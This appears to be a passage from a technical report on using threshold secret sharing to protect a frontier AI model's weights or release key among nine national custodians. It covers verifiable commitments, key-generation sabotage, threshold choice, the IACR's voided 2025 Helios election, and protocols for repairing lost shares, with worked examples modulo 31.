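In the small example, suppose h = 89 and the extra polynomial has constant term 2. The commitment to the secret is then 13⁷ · 89² = 49. The product 13⁸ · 89⁷ is also 49, and every other candidate secret has one combination that gives the same result. Even an observer with unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing about the secret from the commitment. However, a dealer who knew that 89 = 13⁶ could work out these alternatives and cheat. Secrecy in Pedersen's version is therefore information-theoretic, but protection against false shares is only computational, because it depends on the dealer being unable to find that exponent.

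For long custody this is the better choice. A dealer who wants to hand out false shares has to solve the discrete logarithm problem before the custodians finish checking them, whereas an attacker after the secret has decades. The price is one extra number per custodian, which is trivial when the share is 32 bytes. (Commitments are also useful during repairs, when the computational guarantee has to hold for longer.)

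Pedersen's version would keep the secret hidden even if discrete logarithms had become easier to compute. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that a new group of 21 cryptographers is offering advice on disclosing broken cryptography amid "unconfirmed speculation" about AI-assisted codebreaking, but that is not evidence that discrete logarithms have become easier.

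Neither method shows that the secret decrypts the model. The commitments prove that all the shares fit one polynomial, whose constant term is the secret, but the auditor still has to check the key.

### Sabotage during key generation

Without a dealer, every custodian can try to tamper with the key. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes*, a 2024 disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a single participant could secretly raise the threshold in ten pieces of software that use distributed key generation.

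The flaw arises because the participants' polynomials are added together, and the sum has the degree of the highest one. A participant who contributes a polynomial of higher degree than agreed therefore raises the number of shares needed to recover the key. In the small example, each custodian is supposed to contribute a parabola. If one contributed a polynomial of degree five, recovery would take six shares, but there are only five custodians. Feldman's check does not prevent this if the software accepts a longer list of commitments, because every share matches the longer list.

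To fix this, the software should count the commitments each participant publishes and stop if there are not exactly t, because a threshold of t means t coefficients. Trail of Bits noticed the problem while reviewing code for the company Chainflip, whose code already made this check. Maintainers of eight of the ten affected programs eventually replied, and four reported that they had fixed the flaw or planned to.

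A group that signs messages with its key every day would soon notice that something was wrong, but custodians who might not use an archive key for 20 years could discover the sabotage long after the developer had deleted its own copies. The group would therefore be wise to have exactly six of the nine custodians decrypt a test message before anyone deletes anything.

Benaloh and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which some participants choose the joint key themselves and so know all of it. The attackers must publish their values after seeing everyone else's, and fewer than t participants must be honest. With a threshold of six, four dishonest countries out of nine could learn a key that should take six to use, and everything would look normal to the other five. Torben Pedersen, who also designed the underlying key generation protocol, had assumed at least 2t−1 participants with an honest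 majority, which means at least 11 countries for a threshold of six.

Known remedies work with nine. All participants can commit to their values before anyone reveals any, or each can prove that it knows the exponents behind the values it publishes. Even specialists have missed the problem. Benaloh and colleagues found it in one of the few papers to define a full threshold protocol for elections. The voting system Belenios cites that paper for its security, but avoided the flaw because its designers had added their own proof. Custodians should insist on a version with a published proof that covers their exact threshold, and check that their software follows that version.

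### Choosing the threshold

A t-of-n scheme survives the loss of n−t shares and the theft of t−1. Any n−t+1 custodians can block a release by refusing to take part. A six-of-nine scheme therefore survives three losses and five thefts, and any four custodians can block a release. If the number of custodians stays fixed, raising the threshold by one lets the scheme survive one more theft but one fewer loss.

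Shamir suggested setting n = 2t−1, which balances protection against loss and theft. With nine custodians, the threshold would be five, and the arrangement would survive the loss of four shares or the theft of four. He also thought thresholds suited "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate, because a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it. Forethought used this political reasoning to arrive at six of nine.

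Custodians who deeply distrust one another may want to require everyone's agreement. This gives the best protection against theft and collusion but no protection against the loss of a share.

### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the field's leading conferences, made this choice for its own elections. It votes with Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot and adds up the votes while they are still encrypted. In *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR* (2010), Haber, Benaloh and Halevi reported a trial in which 344 members favoured electronic voting and 32 wanted to keep postal ballots. They judged insiders more likely to attack than outsiders, because insiders had more at stake. The association has used Helios every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026).

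According to IACR (2025), the 2025 election was to fill three director and four officer positions, and voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. The three members of the election committee served as trustees. Each generated a private key, as heise online's *WTF* explains, and decrypting the result took all three keys. The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or work out the result on their own.

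After voting closed, two trustees supplied their part of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Yung is an eminent cryptographer who helped invent a standard method for refreshing shares. All the votes were intact, but nobody could decrypt the totals without his key.

The association declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association also changed the threshold to two of three and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

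Share repair could not have saved the first vote, because repair needs at least t surviving shares, and the threshold was three with only two keys left. With a threshold of two, the remaining trustees could have decrypted the result straight away. Helios had no setting for a lower threshold, according to the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025). But Benaloh and colleagues had already described a workaround in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys, while one alone is still missing a key. However, this also allows two trustees to collude, which requiring all three keys was meant to prevent.

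The association lost about five weeks. Custodians who lost the release key for a frontier model would have to pay to retrain the model, and the result would not be the same model. The case also gives a very rough idea of how often careful people lose keys. If three trustees served in each of the 16 elections from 2010 to 2025 and nobody lost another key, then one key in 48 was lost, and each key only had to last a month or two.

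### How much repair is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each share has a 5% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others. The chance that a given share survives ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without repair, the nine custodians would therefore lose 3.6 shares on average, more than a 6-of-9 arrangement can afford. To find the exact risk, let q be the chance of losing a given share and add up the probabilities of losing four, five and so on up to nine:

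P(failure) = Σ C(9,k) · q^k · (1−q)^(9−k), for k = 4 to 9

Here C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine shares are lost. With q = 0.401, the chance of losing the weights within ten years is about 52%.

Now suppose the custodians repair every lost share at the end of each year. They start every year with nine shares, so the arrangement fails only if they lose four or more in the same year. With q = 0.05, the formula gives a yearly risk of 0.064%. Over ten years the risk is about 0.6%, roughly 80 times lower than without repair.

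The same calculation for other thresholds, again with nine custodians and a 5% yearly loss rate, gives:

| Threshold | Losses survived | Thefts survived | Refusals that block release | Failure within ten years, no repair | Failure within ten years, yearly repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 27% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 52% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 99% | 99% |

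Repairing lost shares makes a higher threshold practical. A seven-of-nine scheme with yearly repair is less likely to lose the key than a five-of-nine scheme without repair, and a thief has to steal seven shares instead of five. Repair can't help when all nine shares are needed, because losing one leaves too few to replace it.

Adding custodians is a weaker alternative. With 12 countries and the threshold still at six, the risk without repair falls from 52% to 16%, but thieves have three more places to steal a share from.

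The value of repair depends heavily on the loss rate, for which there is no good evidence. If each share has a 1% chance of being lost each year, a six-of-nine scheme without repair has only a 0.7% chance of failing within ten years, and custodians might reasonably decide that repair is not worth the trouble. Over 30 years, though, the chance of failure rises to 19%.

The figures with repair are optimistic because they assume that custodians notice every loss by the end of the year and that every repair works. Repair also needs six surviving shares, so it is no longer possible once a fourth share is lost. The figures also assume that shares are lost independently, but a shared cause, such as a fault in a device that several custodians bought, could destroy four at once. Since yearly repair otherwise fails only when four shares are lost in the same year, even a small chance of such an event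 could outweigh the 0.6%.

At a 5% loss rate, the nine countries would need four or five repairs in ten years, and each repair would have to keep the release key as well hidden as it was before.

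## Repairing one share with the enrolment protocol

The enrolment protocol repairs ordinary Shamir shares, so custodians can use it even if their dealer never planned for losses.

### How many helpers a repair needs

Laing and Stinson call a t-of-n scheme a (t, n, d) repairable threshold scheme if a custodian who loses its share (the claimant) can securely reconstruct it with help from d others. "Securely" means that no coalition of up to t−1 custodians learns anything about the secret, whether or not the coalition includes the claimant. d must be at least t, and it can be at most n−1 because only the other custodians can help.

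The lower limit follows from the secrecy of the threshold scheme. A claimant that has lost its share has no secret information to contribute to the repair, so the helpers could carry out the claimant's steps themselves and calculate the share. If t−1 helpers were enough, they would then have t shares, including their own, and could recover the secret. In the small example, if custodians 1 and 2 could calculate custodian 4's share, 6, they would have three points on the parabola and could calculate the secret, 7.

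Any six countries that can restore a seventh country's share could therefore decrypt the weights instead. Repair protocols cannot prevent this. They can only let the six countries restore the share without assembling the release key.

Ideally, d is no larger than necessary. If a repair in the nine-country project needed all eight other countries, one absence would stop it. The enrolment protocol needs only t helpers, in this case any six of the eight, so two could be absent. The claimant could choose among 28 groups of six helpers.

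### Repair as a private sum

The shares of t helpers also determine the claimant's share. It is a weighted sum of the helpers' shares, as in recovering the secret, but with different public multipliers, called Lagrange coefficients. To repair the share of custodian r, the multiplier for helper i is the product of (r−j)/(i−j) over every other helper j.

Suppose custodian 4 has lost its share and custodians 1, 2 and 3 are helping to repair it. Their multipliers are 1, −3 and 3. Multiplying these by their shares, 15, 2 and 30, gives 15, 25 and 28 modulo 31. These add up to 68, which is 6 modulo 31, so the lost share is 6.

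The helpers cannot send these products directly to custodian 4, because it knows the multipliers and could divide them out, recover the shares 15, 2 and 30, and calculate the secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives this reason for not sending shares directly to a custodian that needs a repair. One helper cannot collect and add the products either, because that helper would then learn the secret. Custodian 4 has to learn the total without anyone learning the separate products.

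*Combinatorial techniques for repairing shares in threshold schemes* (Stinson, 2018) traces the basic technique for adding up private numbers to work on secure multi-party computation in the 1980s. *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms* (Benaloh, 1987) is an early example. Like distributed key generation, it relies on the fact that adding up Shamir shares of several numbers gives shares of their sum. Agents who each hold one share of every private number can therefore add up their own shares and reveal only the totals, from which anyone can recover the sum. A coalition of agents below the threshold learns nothing about the private numbers beyond what the sum itself reveals. Benaloh had elections in mind, with each voter splitting a 0 or a 1 among several vote counters, and did not discuss lost shares. Laing and Stinson nevertheless credit this work with a scheme equivalent to the enrolment protocol.

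In 1995, Herzberg and colleagues published a way to recover lost shares. Every custodian with a good share draws a random polynomial that equals zero at the claimant's position, and sends each of the others one point on it. They each add the points they receive to their own share and send the result to the claimant. The claimant can compute the lost share from these disguised shares, but not the secret.

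Nojoumian, Stinson and Grainger (2010), in *Unconditionally Secure Social Secret Sharing Scheme*, considered this method inefficient. With eight good shares, the custodians would have to send 64 values to repair the ninth, compared with 36 under the enrolment protocol. Much of the difference comes from the number of helpers, because the older method would also need 36 values if six custodians helped.

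Nojoumian and colleagues designed the protocol to "enrol" newcomers after the dealer had left, as part of a scheme in which participants gain or lose shares according to how reliably they cooperate. Stinson and Wei (2016), in *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes*, adapted it to repair lost shares. This took little change, because a newcomer's share and a lost share are both points on the same polynomial. The helpers in the nine-country project could use the same procedure to create a share for a tenth country, and it would then take five countries instead of four to block a release.

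### The protocol step by step

The helpers and the claimant first agree on who is taking part, since the multipliers depend on it. Then:

1. Each helper multiplies its share by its multiplier.
2. Each helper splits the product into t random parts that add up to it, one for each helper. It keeps its own part and sends the others out over private channels.
3. Each helper adds up the part it kept and the parts it received.
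4. Each helper sends this sum to the claimant, again over a private channel.
5. The claimant adds up the t sums. The total is its lost share.

To split its product, a helper draws all but one of the parts at random and chooses the last so that the parts add up to the product modulo 31. For example, custodian 1 has the product 15. If it draws 10 and 22, the third part has to be 14, because 10 + 22 + 14 = 46, which leaves remainder 15 when divided by 31. In the table below, each of the first three rows shows how one helper splits its product, and each column shows the parts one helper ends up with.

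| | Part for custodian 1 | Part for custodian 2 | Part for custodian 3 | Total (mod 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 10 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Custodian 2 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 25 |
| Custodian 3 | 8 | 30 | 21 | 28 |
| Sum sent to custodian 4 | 21 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Custodian 4 receives only 21, 9 and 7, which add up to 37 and leave remainder 6 when divided by 31. The repair works because adding up the nine parts by column gives the same total as adding them by row. Custodian 4 could calculate the other custodians' shares from the row totals, but it sees only the column totals.

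Only the claimant and the helpers have to take part, and everyone's existing share stays valid. If a helper drops out before sending its sum, the claimant cannot finish, and the group has to start again with a replacement helper, new multipliers and new random parts.

The steps are the same for a release key, although the numbers are 32 bytes long. If the weights themselves are split, rather than a key, custodians would repeat the procedure for every block of the file. Stinson and Wei show that the procedure also works for ramp schemes. With thresholds of three and six, a repair takes six helpers, and any three custodians still learn nothing about the secret.

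### Why a small coalition learns nothing

Anyone who holds t−1 shares can calculate the secret from one more share, and every other share from the secret. The repair is therefore safe if a coalition of t−1 custodians learns nothing about any other share. Nojoumian and colleagues consider coalitions with and without the claimant.

Suppose that custodians 1 and 2 collude against the others. They know their own rows of the table, and they know the 8 and the 30 that custodian 3 sent them. The only part they are missing is the 21 that custodian 3 kept. They can try out each possible value for it:

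| If custodian 3 kept | its product would be | its share would be | and the secret would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 23 | 0 |
| 21 | 28 | 30 | 7 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 29 | 5 | 12 | 20 |

Each of the 31 possible secrets corresponds to exactly one value of the missing part. The 8 and the 30 do not make any secret more likely, because any two of custodian 3's parts are completely random, whatever its product is. So the coalition is left with the same 31 parabolas as before the repair. It does not learn the repaired share either, since that share would give it the secret.

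Suppose that the claimant, custodian 4, colludes with custodian 1. They know the shares 6 and 15 and every part that custodian 1 sent or received. They don't know four parts: 19 and 3 from custodian 2, and 30 and 21 from custodian 3. Custodian 4 also received the sums 9 and 7. They subtract custodian 1's parts from these and learn that the two unknown parts in the second column add up to 18 and the two in the third column add up to 24, which gives them two equations for four unknowns.

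Many other combinations fit what the coalition saw. If custodian 2 had sent custodian 3 a 20 instead of a 3, and custodian 3 had kept a 4 instead of a 21, the coalition would have seen the same numbers. But the shares of custodians 2 and 3 would have been 17 and 14, and the secret would have been 8. For each of the 31 possible secrets, there are 31 ways to fill in the four unknown parts, so the coalition again has no reason to prefer one secret to another, however much computing power it has.

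A coalition could also include custodian 5, which is neither a helper nor the claimant. Custodian 5 would contribute its share but no messages, so it would be no more useful than a corrupt helper.

Further repairs do not weaken the guarantee as long as the helpers draw new random parts each time. A coalition could use its members' shares and its own random numbers to generate messages with the same probabilities as those it sees during the repairs, so it learns no more from 50 repairs than from one.

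### Fewer messages

In the original protocol, each of the t helpers sends a part to each of the other t−1 helpers and then a sum to the claimant. This takes t(t−1) + t = t² messages, or 36 with a threshold of six. The *Repairable Threshold Scheme* module in frost-core, a published software library for threshold signatures, uses this version.

Laing and Stinson found that almost half of the messages are unnecessary. In their reduced version, a helper sends parts only to helpers with lower numbers. Custodian 1 does not split its product at all and keeps the whole 15. Custodian 2 splits its 25 into 3 for custodian 1 and 22 for itself. Custodian 3 still splits its 28 into 8, 30 and 21. The sums are then:

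- custodian 1: 15 + 3 + 8 = 26
- custodian 2: 22 + 30 = 52 = 21 (mod 31)
- custodian 3: 21

The total is 26 + 21 + 21 = 68, which again leaves remainder 6. The repair takes six messages instead of nine.

This is still safe because each pair of helpers agrees on a random number, which one subtracts and the other adds. Custodian 3 subtracts 30 from its product and custodian 2 adds 30 to its sum, so the 30s cancel in the total but disguise what each custodian sends. If the claimant colludes with t−2 helpers, they still don't know the number that the two honest helpers agreed on. The original protocol has every pair exchange two such numbers, one in each direction, but one is enough.

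In general, a repair takes t(t+1)/2 messages, which is 21 for the nine-country project. Fifteen go from one helper to another and six go to the claimant. The messages total 672 bytes for a 32-byte release key but would total 21 terabytes for shares of a 1-terabyte weight file, which is a good reason to look at schemes with larger shares but much less traffic.

Laing and Stinson also prove that no "oblivious" protocol for privately adding up the helpers' products can use fewer messages. In an oblivious protocol, who sends a message to whom in each round does not depend on the secret numbers or random choices. The proof shows that at least one message must pass between every two of the t+1 parties (the t helpers and the claimant).

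Each of the t(t+1)/2 pairs among the t+1 parties has to exchange at least one message. If two parties never did, each would communicate only with the other t−1 parties, who could collude to learn every message the two had sent or received. A helper's messages must determine its product, because otherwise two different products could lead to the same messages and the claimant would sometimes get the wrong total. The claimant's messages must determine the total, because the claimant has nothing else to calculate it from. The coalition could therefore work out both parties' values, which would give it enough shares to find the secret.

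In the small example, if custodians 2 and 3 exchanged nothing, custodian 2 would not receive the 30 from custodian 3 and would send the claimant only the 22 it had kept. Custodian 1 knows the missing 3. Together, custodian 1 and the claimant could add 22 and 3 to get custodian 2's product, 25, then divide it by −3 to find custodian 2's share, 2, giving them a third share.

Chor and Kushilevitz had already proved a similar limit in *A communication-privacy tradeoff for modular addition* (1993), for groups in which everyone contributes a number and learns the total. Laing and Stinson adapted the argument to a claimant who contributes nothing and alone learns the total. The limit applies only to adding private numbers, so a scheme that repairs shares another way can send less data.

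### Compared with rebuilding the secret in a guarded room

Without a repair protocol, six countries would have to rebuild the release key on one computer. They could do this in a guarded room, calculate the missing share or deal nine new ones, and then destroy the computer.

The host country, the computer's supplier and the technician who set it up could all tamper with it and copy the key. The delegates could check that the computer had no network connection and watch someone crush it afterwards, but they could not see what it did while running.

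Repair removes this exposure because no machine, or group of machines belonging to fewer than t custodians, ever holds enough information to calculate the secret. Someone who tampers with one helper's computer gets one share, not the whole key they would get by tampering with the computer in the guarded room.

With the enrolment protocol, six countries still have to take their shares out of storage and load them into working computers, probably on the same day. An attacker who already controls all six computers gets the key with either method. The six countries can also still agree to decrypt the weights without the other countries' knowledge.

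One advantage of dealing new shares is that any remaining old ones become worthless once enough custodians have destroyed their old shares. Repair recreates the lost share with the same value, so if custodian 4 thinks it has lost a share that was in fact stolen, the thief's copy remains valid after the repair.

If custodians expected only one repair in the lifetime of the archive, rebuilding the key in a well-run room might be good enough. But the risk adds up over several repairs. If each rebuilding had, say, a 1% chance of leaking the key, five would bring the total risk to almost 5%, and a leak could not be undone.

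The custodians can also combine the two approaches. Seven delegations could meet in one building, each with its own computer, and run the repair by handing one another numbers on paper. A 32-byte number takes 64 characters to write down, and the reduced version needs only 21 such numbers. The meeting would be tedious, but no computer would hold the whole key and nothing would have to travel over a network.

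### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes fewer than t colluders, including the claimant if it colludes. A custodian whose systems an attacker has broken into counts as a colluder, even if it knows nothing about the attack. Since repaired shares keep their old values, a share stolen in 2027 still counts toward t in 2040.

Each helper also needs good random numbers. In the original protocol, custodian 1 drew a 10 for itself and sent 22 and 14 to the others. If its random number generator were faulty and custodians 2 and 3 could predict the 10, they could add up all three parts and get 15, which is custodian 1's share and would complete their set of three. Faulty generators have caused serious failures in other cryptographic systems.

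Keeping the channels private for decades may be the hardest requirement to meet. An eavesdropper who reads only the three sums sent to custodian 4 learns its share. One who reads all nine messages of the original protocol learns the secret without corrupting any custodian. For example, custodian 1 received 3 and 8 and sent a sum of 21, so it kept 10. Adding the 22 and the 14 it sent out gives its product, 15. The same method reveals the other two products. The six messages of the reduced version together also reveal the secret.

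Custodians will normally encrypt these messages, but secrecy is then only as strong as the encryption and no longer information-theoretic, as Herzberg and colleagues note about their own protocol for refreshing shares. A state could record all the traffic of a repair and wait until it can break the encryption, as it could with the encrypted weights. Many encrypted connections still begin with a key exchange that a large quantum computer could break, so a single repair over such connections could be easier to attack than the AES encryption of the weights. Custodians who had accepted terabyte-sized shares to avoid relying on any cipher would then be relying on one.

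For key shares, this is easy to avoid. Custodians can deliver the messages by hand, or encrypt them with one-time pads exchanged in person beforehand. In the reduced version, each pair of parties uses up 32 bytes of pad per repair, so a pad for a thousand repairs would take only 32 kilobytes. But the pads need the same protection as the shares. A custodian that has lost its share in a fire has probably lost its pads too, and someone would have to bring it new ones before the repair could start. For terabyte-sized shares, each message would need a terabyte of pad.

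Finally, the proof assumes that every custodian follows the protocol correctly. Stinson and Wei describe the colluders as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they send the right numbers at every step and only afterwards pool what they have seen. The protocol does not check this. If custodian 3 sent custodian 4 an 8 instead of a 7, by mistake or on purpose, custodian 4 would store 7 as its share instead of 6. A later release by custodians 2, 4 and 5 would reconstruct the secret as 2 instead of 7. Until then, nobody would have reason to think the repair had failed.

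## Repairing large shares with less traffic

Repair traffic is the total size of all messages in one repair divided by the size of the secret. With the reduced enrolment protocol, a six-of-nine scheme has a repair traffic of 21. That is trivial for a 32-byte release key but a burden for shares of a 1-terabyte (TB) weight file.

An ordinary gigabit connection would move the 21 TB in about two days, but a site that follows RAND's advice to limit outgoing data would need much longer. The highest-numbered helper sends six messages of 1 TB each, which would take about ten weeks at 1 megabyte per second.

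Most published ways to cut this traffic give each custodian a larger share, so that the data needed for a repair is already in the right places.

### Sharing every share again

The simplest method is to back up each share with the other custodians. The dealer splits the secret into shares as usual, then treats each share as a new secret and splits it among everyone else.

In the small example, custodian 4's share is 6. The dealer hides it as the constant term of a new parabola, say 6 + 2x + x² (mod 31), and gives the values 9, 14, 21 and 10 to custodians 1, 2, 3 and 5. If custodian 4 loses its share, custodians 1, 2 and 3 send it 9, 14 and 21, and it calculates 3·9 − 3·14 + 21 = 6. The helpers do not need to communicate with one another.

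Laing and Stinson use this method as a baseline for better ones. In the nine-country project, each country would hold its own share and a piece of each of the other eight, so the information rate is 1/9. Six helpers send one piece each, so the repair traffic is 6. Because each backup has a threshold of six, five colluding countries cannot rebuild anyone else's share. For a 1 TB file, each country would store 9 TB and a repair would move 6 TB.

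### Handing out overlapping sub-shares

Stinson and Wei proposed a method that needs no calculation during a repair. The dealer creates a set of sub-shares and gives several to each custodian, making sure that more than one custodian holds each sub-share. A custodian that loses its share collects copies of its sub-shares from the others.

Laing and Stinson illustrate this with a 2-of-12 scheme that has nine sub-shares, numbered 1 to 9:

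| Custodian | Sub-shares | Custodian | Sub-shares | Custodian | Sub-shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 2, 5, 8 | 9 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 3, 6, 9 | 10 | 1, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1, 5, 9 | 11 | 2, 4, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 7 | 8 | 2, 6, 7 | 12 | 3, 5, 7 |

Any two custodians have at most one sub-share in common, so together they hold at least five different ones. The dealer makes the sub-shares with a ramp scheme in which any five recover the secret and any three reveal nothing about it. The secret can then be twice as large as a sub-share, which gives an information rate of 2/3.

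If custodian 5 loses its share, custodian 1 sends it sub-share 2, custodian 2 sends sub-share 5 and custodian 3 sends sub-share 8. The repair traffic is 3/2, compared with 3 for reduced enrolment at the same threshold. The repair reveals nothing new, because custodian 5 receives only what it held before.

Only some groups of three custodians can help custodian 5. Custodians 1, 8 and 12, for example, could supply sub-shares 2 and 5 but not sub-share 8. Each of the three sub-shares that custodian 5 needs has three other holders, and no other custodian holds more than one of them, so 3·3·3 = 27 of the 165 possible groups can help. A group picked at random therefore has a 16% chance of being suitable.

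A claimant that can ask everyone has much better odds. Kacsmar and Stinson (2018), in *A Network Reliability Approach to the Analysis of Combinatorial Repairable Threshold Schemes*, assumed that each custodian is reachable with probability p, independently of the others. A sub-share is unavailable only if all three of its other holders are unreachable, and the claimant needs three sub-shares, so

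P(repair possible) = (1 − (1−p)³)³

and the average number of suitable groups that are fully reachable is 27p³. If p is 0.9, a repair is possible 99.7% of the time, with about 20 suitable groups to choose from. If p is 0.5, the chance falls to 67%, with an average of 3.4 groups. It would still be 97% if any three of the other eleven custodians could help, so the restriction matters most when many custodians are hard to reach. Kacsmar (2018), in *Designing Efficient Algorithms for Combinatorial Repairable Threshold Schemes*, also worked out algorithms for deciding whom to contact.

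Overlapping sub-shares suit low thresholds, and the examples in Laing and Stinson's survey use thresholds of four or less. Kacsmar and Stinson describe designs for any threshold, but for a threshold of six, their rule gives each custodian at least 31 sub-shares, and any two custodians have at most two in common. In a group of nine, the other eight could therefore return at most 16 of the 31 or more sub-shares needed to repair a lost share. Nine countries could instead reuse the 126-piece arrangement for cutting up a model, replacing the pieces with random numbers that add up to the secret. This is secure, and any six helpers can repair a share, but each country would hold 56 sub-shares, each as large as the secret, or 56 TB for a 1 TB file.

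### Borrowing codes from data storage

Data centres have a similar problem when a disk fails and they must refill its replacement from the others. In 2010, Dimakis and colleagues introduced regenerating codes to reduce the data transferred in such repairs. With these codes, any t of n storage sites can recover the whole file, and a site that has lost its data can restore it by downloading a small amount from each of d others.

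Suppose the file has size B, each site stores α, and each helper sends β. Then

B ≤ Σ min(α, (d−i)β), for i = 0 to t−1

The sum adds up the most information that t sites can hold between them. Each site contributes at most α. The first also contributes at most dβ, because its data can be rebuilt from d messages of size β. The second can be rebuilt the same way, but one of its d messages could come from the first site and add nothing new, so it contributes at most (d−1)β. By the same reasoning, this second limit falls by another β with each further site.

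Sites that store less therefore have to download more during a repair. At one extreme, minimum-storage codes reduce α to its minimum, B/t. At the other, minimum-bandwidth codes minimize the download, and each site stores exactly what it downloads in a repair, so α = dβ.

These codes hide nothing by themselves. To turn one into a secret sharing scheme, the dealer fills part of the file with random numbers and puts the secret in the rest. For six of nine with eight helpers and a minimum-bandwidth code, take β to be one number. The six custodians then contribute 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 new numbers, or 33 in total. Any five of them know 30, so only three of the 33 can carry the secret and the other 30 have to be random. Each share consists of eight numbers. In general:

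information rate = (d−t+1)/d

repair traffic = d/(d−t+1)

Laing and Stinson recommend a construction by Shah, Rashmi and Kumar that reaches these values for every valid choice of t, n and d.

A small version for two of five with three helpers, using numbers modulo 11, shows how it works. The secret is the pair 10 and 2, and the dealer draws 7, 3 and 6 at random. The dealer arranges them in a square with the rows (7, 3, 6), (3, 10, 2) and (6, 2, 0), which is symmetric because its first row equals its first column, and so on. Each custodian has three public multipliers, one for each row. Its share is the sum of the rows after multiplication:

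| Custodian | Public multipliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 1 | 10, 4, 9 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 8, 8, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 6 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 6 | 6, 1, 5 |

Suppose custodian 4 loses its share and custodians 1, 2 and 5 help. Each multiplies its own share by custodian 4's multipliers and sends the total. Custodian 1 calculates 4·5 + 2·4 + 1·8 = 36, which leaves remainder 3. Custodians 2 and 5 get 2 and 9. Because the square is symmetric, each helper would get the same result by applying its own multipliers to custodian 4's share. Custodian 4 therefore has three equations for the three numbers it lost:

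x + y + z = 3

2x + 4y + z = 2

5x + 4y + 6z = 9 (mod 11)

The only solution is 7, 1 and 6. The helpers sent three numbers and the secret contains two, so the repair traffic is 3/2 the size of the secret.

### Why one kind of code is safe and the other can leak

In a minimum-bandwidth code, custodian 4 could have calculated all three messages from its original share, so it learns nothing from the repair that it did not know before the loss, however often it asks. An eavesdropper who reads every message learns custodian 4's share but not the secret, whereas reading every message in an enrolment repair would reveal the secret.

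In a minimum-storage code, the claimant downloads more data than it keeps, and the surplus is information about other custodians' shares. In a six-of-nine scheme with eight helpers, it downloads 8/3 times the size of its share. With only six helpers, it downloads as much data as six full shares, which is the whole file, so the code cannot hide any secret. Guang, Lu and Fu (2014) warn in *Repairable Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes* that a malicious participant could keep reporting its share lost until it had collected enough to recover the secret.

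The dealer can prevent this by using more random data, but then little room is left for the secret. If all t−1 colluders can observe their own repairs, the secret can be no larger than

(1 − 1/(d−t+1))^(t−1)

times the size of a share, according to a bound that Laing and Stinson apply. With eight helpers this is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. For a 1 TB file, each share would take up 7.6 TB and a repair would move about 20 TB. A minimum-bandwidth code needs less than 3 TB for each.

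Combining Shamir's scheme with a regenerating code is also unsafe unless the result is checked. Guang and colleagues give a two-of-four example, modulo 11, in which custodian 3's share contains the numbers 4s + 8a and 10s + a, where s is the secret and a is random. Subtracting eight times the second number from the first leaves s, so custodian 3 can find the secret alone. They fixed this with a special kind of polynomial, but their scheme has an information rate of only 1/d, which is 1/8 with eight helpers, compared with 3/8 for the construction by Shah, Rashmi and Kumar.

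### Keeping shares small by repairing many blocks together

Huang and Bruck (2017), in *Generic Secure Repair for Distributed Storage*, attribute the large shares to a restriction in these codes that lets helpers send data to the claimant but not receive any. If helpers can also exchange data, as in the enrolment protocol, ordinary Shamir shares are enough.

Repairing several blocks of a file at once reduces the traffic. In a six-of-nine scheme, each of six helpers takes four blocks of its share and uses a ramp scheme to split them into nine pieces, each the size of one block. Any five of these pieces reveal nothing about those blocks. Each of the nine custodians, including the claimant, receives one piece from every helper and combines the six pieces using the usual multipliers. The claimant then collects the nine results and uses them to recover its four lost blocks.

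The helpers send 48 pieces, not counting those that custodians would send to themselves, and the claimant receives eight results. Repairing four blocks therefore takes 56 block-sized messages, or 14 per block. Reduced enrolment needs 21 per block, and Laing and Stinson proved that a private sum cannot take fewer messages. Their limit applies to the number of messages, and Huang and Bruck reduce traffic by making each message smaller. All eight other countries have to take part, but two of them only combine and forward pieces and can leave their own shares in storage.

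### The methods compared for six of nine

| Method | Helpers | Information rate | Repair traffic | 1 TB file: share size | 1 TB file: data sent | 32-byte key: share size | 32-byte key: data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sharing | 6 | 1/9 | 6 | 9 TB | 6 TB | 288 bytes | 192 bytes |
| Enrolment | 6 | 1 | 36 | 1 TB | 36 TB | 32 bytes | 1,152 bytes |
| Reduced enrolment | 6 | 1 | 21 | 1 TB | 21 TB | 32 bytes | 672 bytes |
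| Huang and Bruck's parallel repair | 6, plus 2 forwarding | 1 | 14 | 1 TB | 14 TB | 32 bytes | 448 bytes |
| Minimum-bandwidth code | 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 6 TB | 6 TB | 192 bytes | 192 bytes |
| Minimum-bandwidth code | 7 | 2/7 | 7/2 | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB | 112 bytes | 112 bytes |
| Minimum-bandwidth code | 8 | 3/8 | 8/3 | 2.7 TB | 2.7 TB | about 85 bytes | about 85 bytes |

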